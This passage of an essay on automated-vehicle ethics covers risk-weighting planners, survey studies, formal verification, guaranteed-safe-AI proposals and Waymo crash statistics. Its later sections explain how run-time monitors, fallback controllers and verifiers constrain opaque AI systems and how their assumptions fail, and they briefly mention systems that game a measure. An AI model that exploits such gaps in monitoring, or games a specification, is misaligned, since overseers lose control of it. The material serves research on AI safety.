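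Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in the tests and left the final weights to public agreement. Equal weights can lead the planner to choose a path that makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose one path puts risks of 0.001 and 0.003 on two people, and another puts 0.003 on both. The first path has an average risk of 0.002 and a difference of 0.002, which add up to 0.004. The second has an average of 0.003 and no difference, so its total is only 0.003, and the planner chooses it if the paths are otherwise alike. A lower weight on equality would prevent this, but somebody has to notice the problem and choose the weight.

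Later work addresses whose risk to count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that planners usually treat risk as possible harm to the automated car, and proposes a planner that can switch to any other road user's perspective. Some researchers still train systems on trolley cases. The system in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) learned from 200 imminent collisions in which it could not brake and received the number of pedestrians in each direction. The preferences it learned came from only two people. In tests, it picked the action with the fewest casualties 42.5 per cent of the time and often chose self-sacrifice instead.

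### What people accept

Philosophers had suspected that people would judge risky choices quite differently from choices with certain outcomes. Krügel and Uhl tested this in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022) with 1,011 Americans, showing each a single dilemma. The figures appear in Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024).

In the ordinary trolley case, 92 per cent of participants would divert the trolley from five people towards one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of escape, 91 per cent still would. Support then fell gradually as the five's chances improved, reaching 49 per cent when they had an 80 per cent chance of escape. At that point the expected number of deaths is one either way, so the expected-value rule favours neither choice, and participants were almost evenly divided. Most participants evidently did not follow the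 rival rule, which would have spared the lone person as soon as the five had any chance of escape, because only he faced certain death.

A further study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car on a narrowing road, with five workers on one side and one on the other. The risk of an accident was 1 per cent for the lone worker and between 0.2 and 1 per cent for the group. The pattern of responses was nearly the same, and 90 per cent of participants put the lone worker at risk when the probabilities were equal. Judgements about trolleys may therefore carry over to small risks better than critics expected, which supports Keeling's defence of trolley cases. But participants were given exact probabilities, which a car's designers seldom have.

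Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, also examined how people judge a car's actions when the probabilities of a collision are unknown. In two experiments with 1,638 participants in total, a car could stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, or swerve, and either action might hit someone. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but varied less when they did not. Many seemed to regard stopping in the lane as a reasonable default, even where swerving would have caused less expected harm. The second experiment asked about cars that had already hit someone. Knowing this affected participants' opinion of stopping less than their opinion of swerving.

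Krügel and Uhl's next experiment was closer to ordinary driving. German participants used a slider with 99 steps to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make it less deadly. The shift was small, about two steps for each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers. Participants who imagined riding in the self-driving car chose much the same positions, although this raised their own risk.

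Participants gave up nothing by making these apparently generous choices, and people may be less generous when they buy a car. The sample was also initially representative of the German population, but only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study. Still, the answers are evidence against the common engineering goal of only avoiding collisions, since a car built that way would always drive in the middle. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), nearly 11,000 people in eight countries showed similar preferences, whereas preferences in the Moral Machine differed between countries.

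### Defending a choice afterwards

Both rules at the crossing reduce each outcome to a number. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which does not require this. The decision-maker imagines each important way that each action could turn out and asks, looking back from each outcome, whether the choice would still be defensible given what was known when it was made.

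*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains its decision procedure with Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the toss, because she gave up only an apple for a good chance of a holiday. Someone who takes the apple has to admit she passed up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends tossing the coin, without needing a figure for how much more a holiday is worth than an apple. If no action is defensible in every outcome, it recommends the one most acceptable in its most probable outcomes.

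Suppose the car at the crossing has one passenger, p is 0.53 per cent, and the car holds its speed and kills the pedestrian. The company could say she had only about a 1 in 190 chance of stepping out, and that braking would have made the total risk slightly higher. Her family could reply that she was waiting at a crossing in plain view. If the car brakes instead and the passenger dies, the company could say it was giving way to someone waiting to cross and the driver behind should have kept a safe distance. This seems the better defence, even though the total risks are almost equal, because it relies on who had the right of way and who caused the danger. Neither rule considers these factors.

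Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program and tried it on an imagined automated library, using a theory based on consequences, a theory based on prohibitions, and both together. The program can use probabilities expressed in words as well as numbers. They also point out that when a prohibition rules out any action whose chance of breaking a rule exceeds some limit, that limit is open to debate. If designers let it rise with an action's benefits, the prohibition starts to become a calculation of benefits. The same concern applies to the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner.

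A person gives the program its list of possible outcomes. Hansson sensibly advises looking for probable developments that would be hard to defend, but designers can apply this advice only to developments they think of. In Tempe, the dangerous outcome included a sequence of changing labels that nobody at Uber had imagined.

### When the probabilities cannot be trusted

These methods rely on probabilities, so they have the same problem that Héder saw in training data drawn mostly from early adopters. Suppose that a car learned from quiet suburbs that pedestrians like this one step out 0.3 per cent of the time, and now drives in a city where the true figure is 1.5 per cent. It estimates a total risk of 0.0006 for holding its speed and 0.00106 for braking, so it holds its speed. The true total risk of doing so is 0.003, more than twice the 0.0013 for braking. The planner's calculation is correct,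 but it uses the wrong probability. A different ethical rule would not have helped, since at 0.3 per cent the car would hold its speed under both rules. Collecting data in the city would help, but p may change once people there learn how the cars respond to them.

One response is to rely less on consequences when forecasts are poor. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital during a blockade. It can save a patient in one room or a store of insulin in another. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, in which case saving the insulin would save more lives, but it has little time or computing power and its forecast is wrong. Szabo and Modgil propose giving the consequence-based verdict less weight where the forecast is unreliable. In their example, the weight is reduced to a tenth for the room with the insulin, and the choice then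 follows from the rule "fight fires where someone is in immediate danger".

The car at the crossing can follow the rule "give way to people waiting to cross" without estimating p. But Szabo and Modgil also hold that rules deserve less weight in situations the rule-makers did not anticipate, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. An unfamiliar street may be such a situation, and forecasts may also be poor there. If the car gives less weight to both the rule and its forecasts, it has no clear guide.

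### Caution, ranges and withdrawal

Designers can program a car to brake whenever it is unsure. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Chen, Chu and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that approaches a crosswalk at night and cannot tell whether a dim shape is a pedestrian. They recommend precautionary behaviour, including braking when the software's confidence is low. This is a good default at a crossing, where a mistaken stop usually does little harm, and Meder's participants would probably accept it.

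Stopping works less well as a general policy. A machine that refuses all risk cannot move at all, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. Stopping can also create danger or obstruction, as when a Waymo car halted in the middle of a major San Francisco intersection during the morning rush. And braking does not determine where in its lane a car should drive between a cyclist and a lorry.

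A second option is to replace the single estimate with a range. If the designers can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 2 per cent, they can compare the worst total for each action. This is 0.004 for holding speed and 0.0014 for braking, so they should brake. They can also compare how much worse each action could turn out than its alternative. The most is 0.0026 for holding speed and 0.0008 for braking, which again favours braking. If the whole range lies above 0.56 per cent, both of the original rules recommend braking, so a more exact figure would not change the decision.

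However, the designers still have to decide where the range ends. Under a worst-case comparison, the car would hold its speed if the upper end were 0.4 per cent and brake if it were 0.6 per cent, and the data that were insufficient to determine p may not determine its upper limit either. If the designers make the range wide enough to be sure it includes the true value, the car will brake for almost everyone near a kerb.

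The remaining option is to keep the car out of conditions where its probabilities are unreliable. A company that already limits where its cars drive could also keep them off unlit roads at night until it has better data. Withdrawing is harder for a car already on the road, which must first detect that conditions have changed. Roff warns that something wholly new may confuse a learning system instead of alerting it.

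The car must then get out of traffic safely. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her as it pulled over to the side of the road. Krügel notes that many automated vehicles are not designed to detect collisions reliably. Pulling over is normally cautious, but a car cannot determine when it should stay where it is if it fails to detect that it has hit someone.

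## What a mathematical proof of behaviour covers

The rules for choosing under risk require an estimate of how likely each outcome is. Designers don't need that estimate for an outcome they can prove will never occur. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Charisi and colleagues report that roboticists already use it widely to analyse how robots navigate and make decisions. The guarantee is logical and applies to a model of the system under stated assumptions.

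### How formal verification works

To prove how a system will behave, engineers need a formal description of the system, a property written in a formal language, and a way to check the description against the property. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe two main methods. In deductive verification, engineers describe the system in logical formulas and prove that the property follows from them. In model checking, a program checks whether the property holds in every possible execution of a model of the system.

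A very small example comes from a talk by Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. A robot's decision program has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. A "belief" here is just a statement that the program has stored after other software has processed the sensor data. The property to prove is

always (B(obstacle) → try(stop)),

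which means that whenever the program believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. Each of the two beliefs can be present or absent, so there are four cases. If a programmer had mistakenly given the path rule priority, the checker would find the fault in the case where both beliefs are present.

The property covers only what the program believes and what it tries to do. If the camera misses an obstacle, the robot can drive into it without violating the property. The same is true if the program orders a stop and the brakes fail.

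With 20 independent beliefs there are about a million combinations, which a computer can still check, but each further belief doubles the number. Engineers therefore keep the part they want to verify small. They must also ensure that the model matches the real program. A checker called AJPF needs no separate model of the program because it examines the program itself. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, so the check does not slow the agent down. The checker still needs a description of the inputs the program might receive.

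### An aircraft that chooses the least bad option

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to the program that Charisi and colleagues describe, which ranks ethical principles and selects the least unethical action. Its main example is an uncrewed aircraft. A separate planner proposes plans for the aircraft and labels each with the principles it would violate. In one version of the ranking, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

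To compare two plans, the program ignores the violations they share and finds the worst remaining violation in each plan. The plan with the more serious one is worse. If the two are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. Suppose an aircraft on the ground can turn left, damaging itself and some airport equipment, or turn right, damaging itself and perhaps hitting people. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the program compares damaging the equipment with perhaps hitting people, and turns left.

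Dennis and Fisher describe how the team checked an emergency landing. The aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field with people in it. Each site could be available or not, which gives 16 combinations. The checker tried them and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. Another check left the content of the plans open and tried every combination of principles they might violate. With four principles, each plan has 16 possible sets of violations, so three plans give 4,096 cases.

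The team proved that the program always chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Whatever labels the planner gives the plans, the program will not choose one that ranks below another on the list. The proof does not show that the labels are true. If the planner labels a field as empty when people are standing in it, the aircraft may land on them even though the program behaves as proved. Nor does the proof show that the planner has proposed every reasonable option, or that the aircraft will manage to carry out the chosen plan.

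In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) acknowledged this reliance on outside information. They surveyed programs that reason about ethics, including their own, and found that the case studies either interpreted evidence with very simple methods or supplied the information in a convenient form. In Tempe, a verified ethical program would have received the same wrong description of Elaine Herzberg as the rest of the software.

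Researchers can also prove something about what happens to people if they add assumptions about the system's surroundings. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot that tries to stop a person from falling into a hole. Dennis summarises the result by saying that if the robot can always find a safe path to the person when it believes she is in danger, she does not fall. The team also calculated the probability that she would fall. This conditional result is more useful than a statement about the robot's intentions, but someone still has to find out whether the robot will notice the danger and whether a safe path will exist.

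### A correct program with the wrong rules

A proof can also succeed when the rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that was supposed to get people out during a fire. It used the principle of double effect, which permits an action with a bad consequence only if that consequence is unintended, is outweighed by the good, and is not the means of achieving that good.

The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating the house during a fire at night would therefore score 9. But people needed the lights to see their way out. This made a slightly bad consequence the means of saving everyone, so the principle forbade the plan and the house did not evacuate.

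The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher point out that people asked to approve its rules might easily have missed the problem. They therefore recommend checking both that a program follows its rules and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating during a fire, day or night. Checking scenarios can reveal a bad rule, but only when somebody has thought of the scenario and knows the right answer. Even after finding this fault, the program's developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

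### What undecidability rules out

Some arguments against verifying ethical behaviour rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about the limits of computation. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does rather than how its code is written, and if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to "never steers towards a person", because some driving programs have this property and others lack it.

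The theorem follows from an earlier result about whether programs stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if the checker outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker can exist.

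For any program P, we can build a driving program that runs P in the background, drives safely while P is running, and steers at the nearest pedestrian if P stops. This driving program is safe only if P never stops. A checker that could determine whether any given driving program is safe could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) builds a trolley case on this result. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley towards workers on the track, and release her if it could not. The robot has the complete source code and one choice is clearly right, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have written. This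 remains true even if her software is guaranteed to finish quickly on every input, because there are infinitely many inputs. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves a similar theorem about whether an agent's policy complies with a set of duties.

These theorems rule out a single method that gives the correct answer for all programs, but, as Englert and colleagues accept, it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. The robot with two rules, for example, has only four cases, which anyone can check by hand. A verifier can also return a third result, "not proved", and a developer can refuse to use any program that receives it. A car company that rejects a harmless program this way only has to write another one, but in the railway story the same policy would keep some innocent engineers in custody, which is why the robot there needs an exact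 answer.

The theorems apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all. But a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, engineers therefore have to design a program so that someone can verify it. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises giving high-level decisions to components that follow explicit rules, so that people can inspect their choices. This advice is hard to apply to a car that learned to drive from recordings.

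### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it without understanding what it has learned. Suppose a tiny network decides when to brake. Its inputs are the car's closing speed x₁ and the gap ahead x₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two artificial neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9),

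and the car brakes if the output y = h₁ − 0.5h₂ is above 0.5. The engineers want to prove that it brakes whenever the speed is high (x₁ at least 0.8) and the gap is small (x₂ at most 0.2).

A quick method is to find the range of each neuron separately. In this region h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so y is at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. That is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the estimate is too pessimistic, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 1, and x₁ cannot have both values at once. The engineers can instead separate the case where h₂ is zero from the case where it is positive. y is at least 0.7 in the first case and at least 0.55 in the second, so the network always brakes in this region.

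The exact method needs much more computation as networks grow, because each neuron of this kind can be on or off. A network with 50 of them has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, although a good verifier can rule out many at once. Quick methods work on larger networks, but their estimates tend to get looser with each layer, so they may fail to prove a property even when the network has it.

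It is also hard to find a useful property to prove. In the braking example the inputs are speeds and distances, so engineers can write down when the car ought to brake. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove that the network will give a particular image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small set amount. This can rule out some attacks that add noise humans cannot see. But the proof covers only images very close to the one tested, and if the network misclassified that image, the proof shows that it will misclassify the others too.

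Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formally verifying ethical systems that learn entirely from data might be beyond current capabilities. Two years later, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still assigned high-level decisions to a program with explicit beliefs and goals, partly because engineers can verify such a program. This is only one design, but as with the 2016 aircraft, the strategy is to verify the decisions and use other evidence for perception.

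### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend formal guarantees to much more capable AI systems. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system that could do serious harm, and propose that developers supply three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
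- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a driverless car, the world model would include the vehicle, the weather, the road and the possible behaviour of other road users. The specification could be a ranked set of rules about traffic law and avoiding collisions.

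The system can remain opaque, because the verifier can check each output without examining how the system produced it. One example is a language model that translates software from the programming language C into Rust. If the verifier proves that the new program does the same as the old one, nobody needs to trust the language model. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. This method suits translation because "does the same as the old program" can often be defined exactly, and the world model needs to cover little more than the program's inputs and what an attacker might do.

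A street is much harder to model. The world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and a proof based on a wrong model does not guarantee how the real car will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

They first say that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

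(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second. Over an hour it makes 36,000 decisions, and the guarantee is about 96.5 per cent. Over 1,000 hours the guarantee falls to practically zero. The car may still drive safely all that time, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The developers also need evidence for the value of ε, which the proof cannot provide.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This may be true of the most extreme dangers, but ordinary ones can arise without complicated plans. Uber's self-driving car killed someone because it predicted her movement badly. And even if an AI system has an accurate world model, people may not be able to extract and check it.

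Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since a regulator can challenge an assumption that a company has written down, but the assumption may still be false. They accept that if nobody can model the world well enough to establish a property, presumably no method can ensure it. Héder could agree, since he doubts that designers can know enough to build such a model.

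People are especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the system is safe across a whole range of human behaviour. A pedestrian one metre from a car's path, for example, might step out at up to two metres per second and be in the car's path in half a second. Even if it reacts instantly, a car that brakes at 8.8 m/s² can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 4.4 metres per second (about 10 mph) or less. To guarantee this for everyone on the pavement, a car would have to drive very slowly through most cities. The designers can allow a higher speed by assuming that people seldom step out without warning, but then they are relying on a probability again.

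The specification is also a problem, because "harm" is vague and people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed. Developers can replace it with something measurable, such as the force of a collision, but a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy a measure may find some that defeat its purpose. For example, a car that must never touch a pedestrian could still frighten her into the path of a lorry.

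Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI may help people write better ones. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system where its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a person without defining what a person looks like to a camera. But to prove that no collision occurs, they need an assumption about how often and how badly the car's detector errs. A neural network could instead decide what counts as harm, but the proof would then depend on a component that nobody fully understands.

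One proposal is to start with narrower tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is sensible because such a machine has a limited range of outputs and its makers can list the forbidden ones. A language-model agent with an email account is at the other extreme. Engineers could prove that it never writes to anyone outside an approved list, but not that its messages will never mislead the people on that list.

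### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can use a proof while a system is operating by pairing a complex controller with a simpler one. When a run-time monitor detects that the system is about to leave the conditions covered by the proof, it hands control to the simpler controller. Only the monitor and the simpler controller need to be easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues include this arrangement in their proposal for driverless cars, because a car cannot safely switch off its driving software in traffic.

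Suppose the fallback controller only brakes in a straight line, and the engineers want to prove that the car never hits a stationary object ahead. If the car is travelling at speed v, the handover takes a time τ and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, it needs a gap of at least

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

Before each command from the learned planner takes effect, the monitor calculates whether the gap would still be large enough afterwards. If not, the fallback controller brakes. At 13 m/s, with a handover time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the required gap is 13.4 metres. The proof makes no assumptions about the planner, so it holds however opaque the planner is.

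The proof depends on the values in its formula. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 m/s², it needs 25.4 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would hand control to the fallback controller 12 metres too late, and the car would hit the object at about 9 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors to check whether the proof's assumptions still hold, and the fallback controller to rely on weaker assumptions than the main one. A cautious designer could always use the wet-road value, but the car would then brake much more.

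The monitor must also detect the object, though it may not need to classify it, which would have been an advantage in Tempe. But a monitor that brakes for every detected object will brake for steam and plastic bags, and false alarms of this kind led Uber to delay emergency braking. Two controllers can also interfere with each other, as Uber's and Volvo's might have, if engineers haven't settled which one controls the brakes.

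Waymo's check on each planned trajectory has a similar purpose, but an AI system performs the check, so it lacks the simplicity that makes a fallback controller easy to verify. The fallback action may also be wrong for the situation, as pulling over was for the Cruise taxi.

Héder's caveat about the lower layers applies to the monitor as much as to the planner. If both run on the same processor and it slows down in the heat, the handover takes longer. If the handover takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, a car travelling at 13 metres per second needs a gap 5.2 metres longer. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving the monitor its own computer. If each computer fails once in a thousand trips and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same trip only once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, because the two computers are exposed to the same heat, use the same power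 supply, control the same brakes and perhaps come from the same manufacturer.

Dalrymple and colleagues report that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. In response, the researchers describe a plan to extend proofs down to the processors, sensors and memory chips, and to add a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. This would close many of the gaps between layers. But a proof about a chip's design still assumes that the factory built the chip correctly and that the chip has not worn out. Only the record of other chips shows engineers how often those assumptions fail.

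## How much evidence testing gives

Engineers who cannot prove that a car will behave safely can drive it and count its failures. The count gives them a statistical guarantee that the failure rate is below some limit, even if they don't understand the car's software. But the worst failures are rare, so the engineers need to drive a large number of miles to get a useful limit on them.

### The limit from a clean record

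Suppose a car fails at an average rate of λ per mile, and its failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it drives n miles without failing is then

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so

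upper limit ≈ 3/n.

After 3 million miles without an injury, for example, the limit is one injury per million miles. Testers who always used this method would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty, but this does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below this particular limit.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to cover without killing anyone. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles.

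It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of showing the improvement. An 80 per cent chance requires more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries with the same hundred cars. At the assumed rate, about 99 people would die during that test. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. If the human rate is taken as 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that the cars match it.

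*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar industry estimates for relying on the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 5-billion-mile figure still holds, since a test of that length would include about 43 deaths. But for a car ten times safer than human drivers, the same formula gives only 31 million miles. Such a short test would probably include no deaths, and that result would show only that the death rate is no higher than about ten per 100 million miles. The car would still need at least 275 million miles of testing.

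### Software and prior evidence

Computer scientists encountered this obstacle long before driverless taxis. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the necessary testing would take far too long. They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first extrapolates from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but it still requires too much testing. The second runs several separately written programs side by side and assumes that they fail independently, but confirming this at such low failure rates would also require too much testing.

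Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and more often beyond what they could demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the paper was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

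Testers seldom begin in complete ignorance, and what they already know can reduce the mileage. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that a new car either kills practically nobody or kills at the human rate λ. Before the test, the testers give the second possibility a probability q. After n miles without a death, Bayes's theorem lowers that probability to

q e^(−λn) / [q e^(−λn) + 1 − q].

If q starts at 50 per cent, the cars must drive about 270 million miles to bring it down to 5 per cent. They need only 69 million if earlier evidence has already lowered q to 10 per cent, but 472 million to bring a sceptic down from 90 per cent.

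Evidence for a low q might come from tests of the brakes, proofs about a fallback controller or the record of an earlier model. These are much like the indicators that computational reliabilism uses, and someone has to justify the value of q drawn from them. The stricter the requirement, the more our confidence in the system depends on that value. For software allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, a year of running without failure would barely change q, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from evidence other than the test.

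### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
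| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human figure as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

Independent researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier part of the record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded 78 per cent of the 736 incidents they assessed across all companies.

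Waymo's driverless cars were left with 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Crashes causing injury were 81 per cent less frequent. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against the company. The evidence was weaker for some kinds of crash. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference.

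These results cannot be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can show that a low share of a company's crashes happen at junctions, for instance, but not whether its overall crash rate is low.

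### Which human drivers?

The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across whole urban areas without either adjustment. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and theirs is 1.27. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark. That comparison mixes two ways of counting crashes, but it suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though how many fewer is uncertain.

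Both benchmarks include people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. This is appropriate for estimating the effect of replacing average drivers with robotaxis, but a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi might want a comparison with sober professionals. Waymo points out that no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers across the same range of crashes. It compares its software in simulation with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

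Newer cars explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS analysis had nobody inside. But the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

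### Can deaths be compared?

Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars up to the end of 2024, by which time the cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 for every 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the distance the Waymo cars drove.

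At that human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The figure is rough, because Waymo has since changed where it does most of its driving. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes or only one, the difference from human drivers would be statistically significant, but with two or three it might not be. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

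### Moral qualities that crash counts miss

A low crash rate matters morally because fewer people get hurt, but crash counts don't measure whether a car behaves well in other ways. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company reported no collisions, so those violations do not appear in the table. The table also leaves out cases where a car blocks a junction without touching anyone or frightens a pedestrian into stepping back.

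An overall injury rate also may not show who bears the remaining risk. Suppose wheelchair users suffer 1 per cent of injuries, and their injury rate doubles while everyone else's falls by 82 per cent. The overall rate would still fall by 80 per cent. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists, so a large shift of risk onto any of these groups is unlikely. It does not break down the pedestrian figure by age or disability.

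Testers can apply the same statistics to other kinds of behaviour if they define a failure and count it. If a car gives way at 3,000 crossings where someone is waiting, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in a thousand. A fleet can collect that evidence quickly because such crossings are common. It is harder to agree on what counts as giving way and who counts as waiting.

### When past miles are a poor guide

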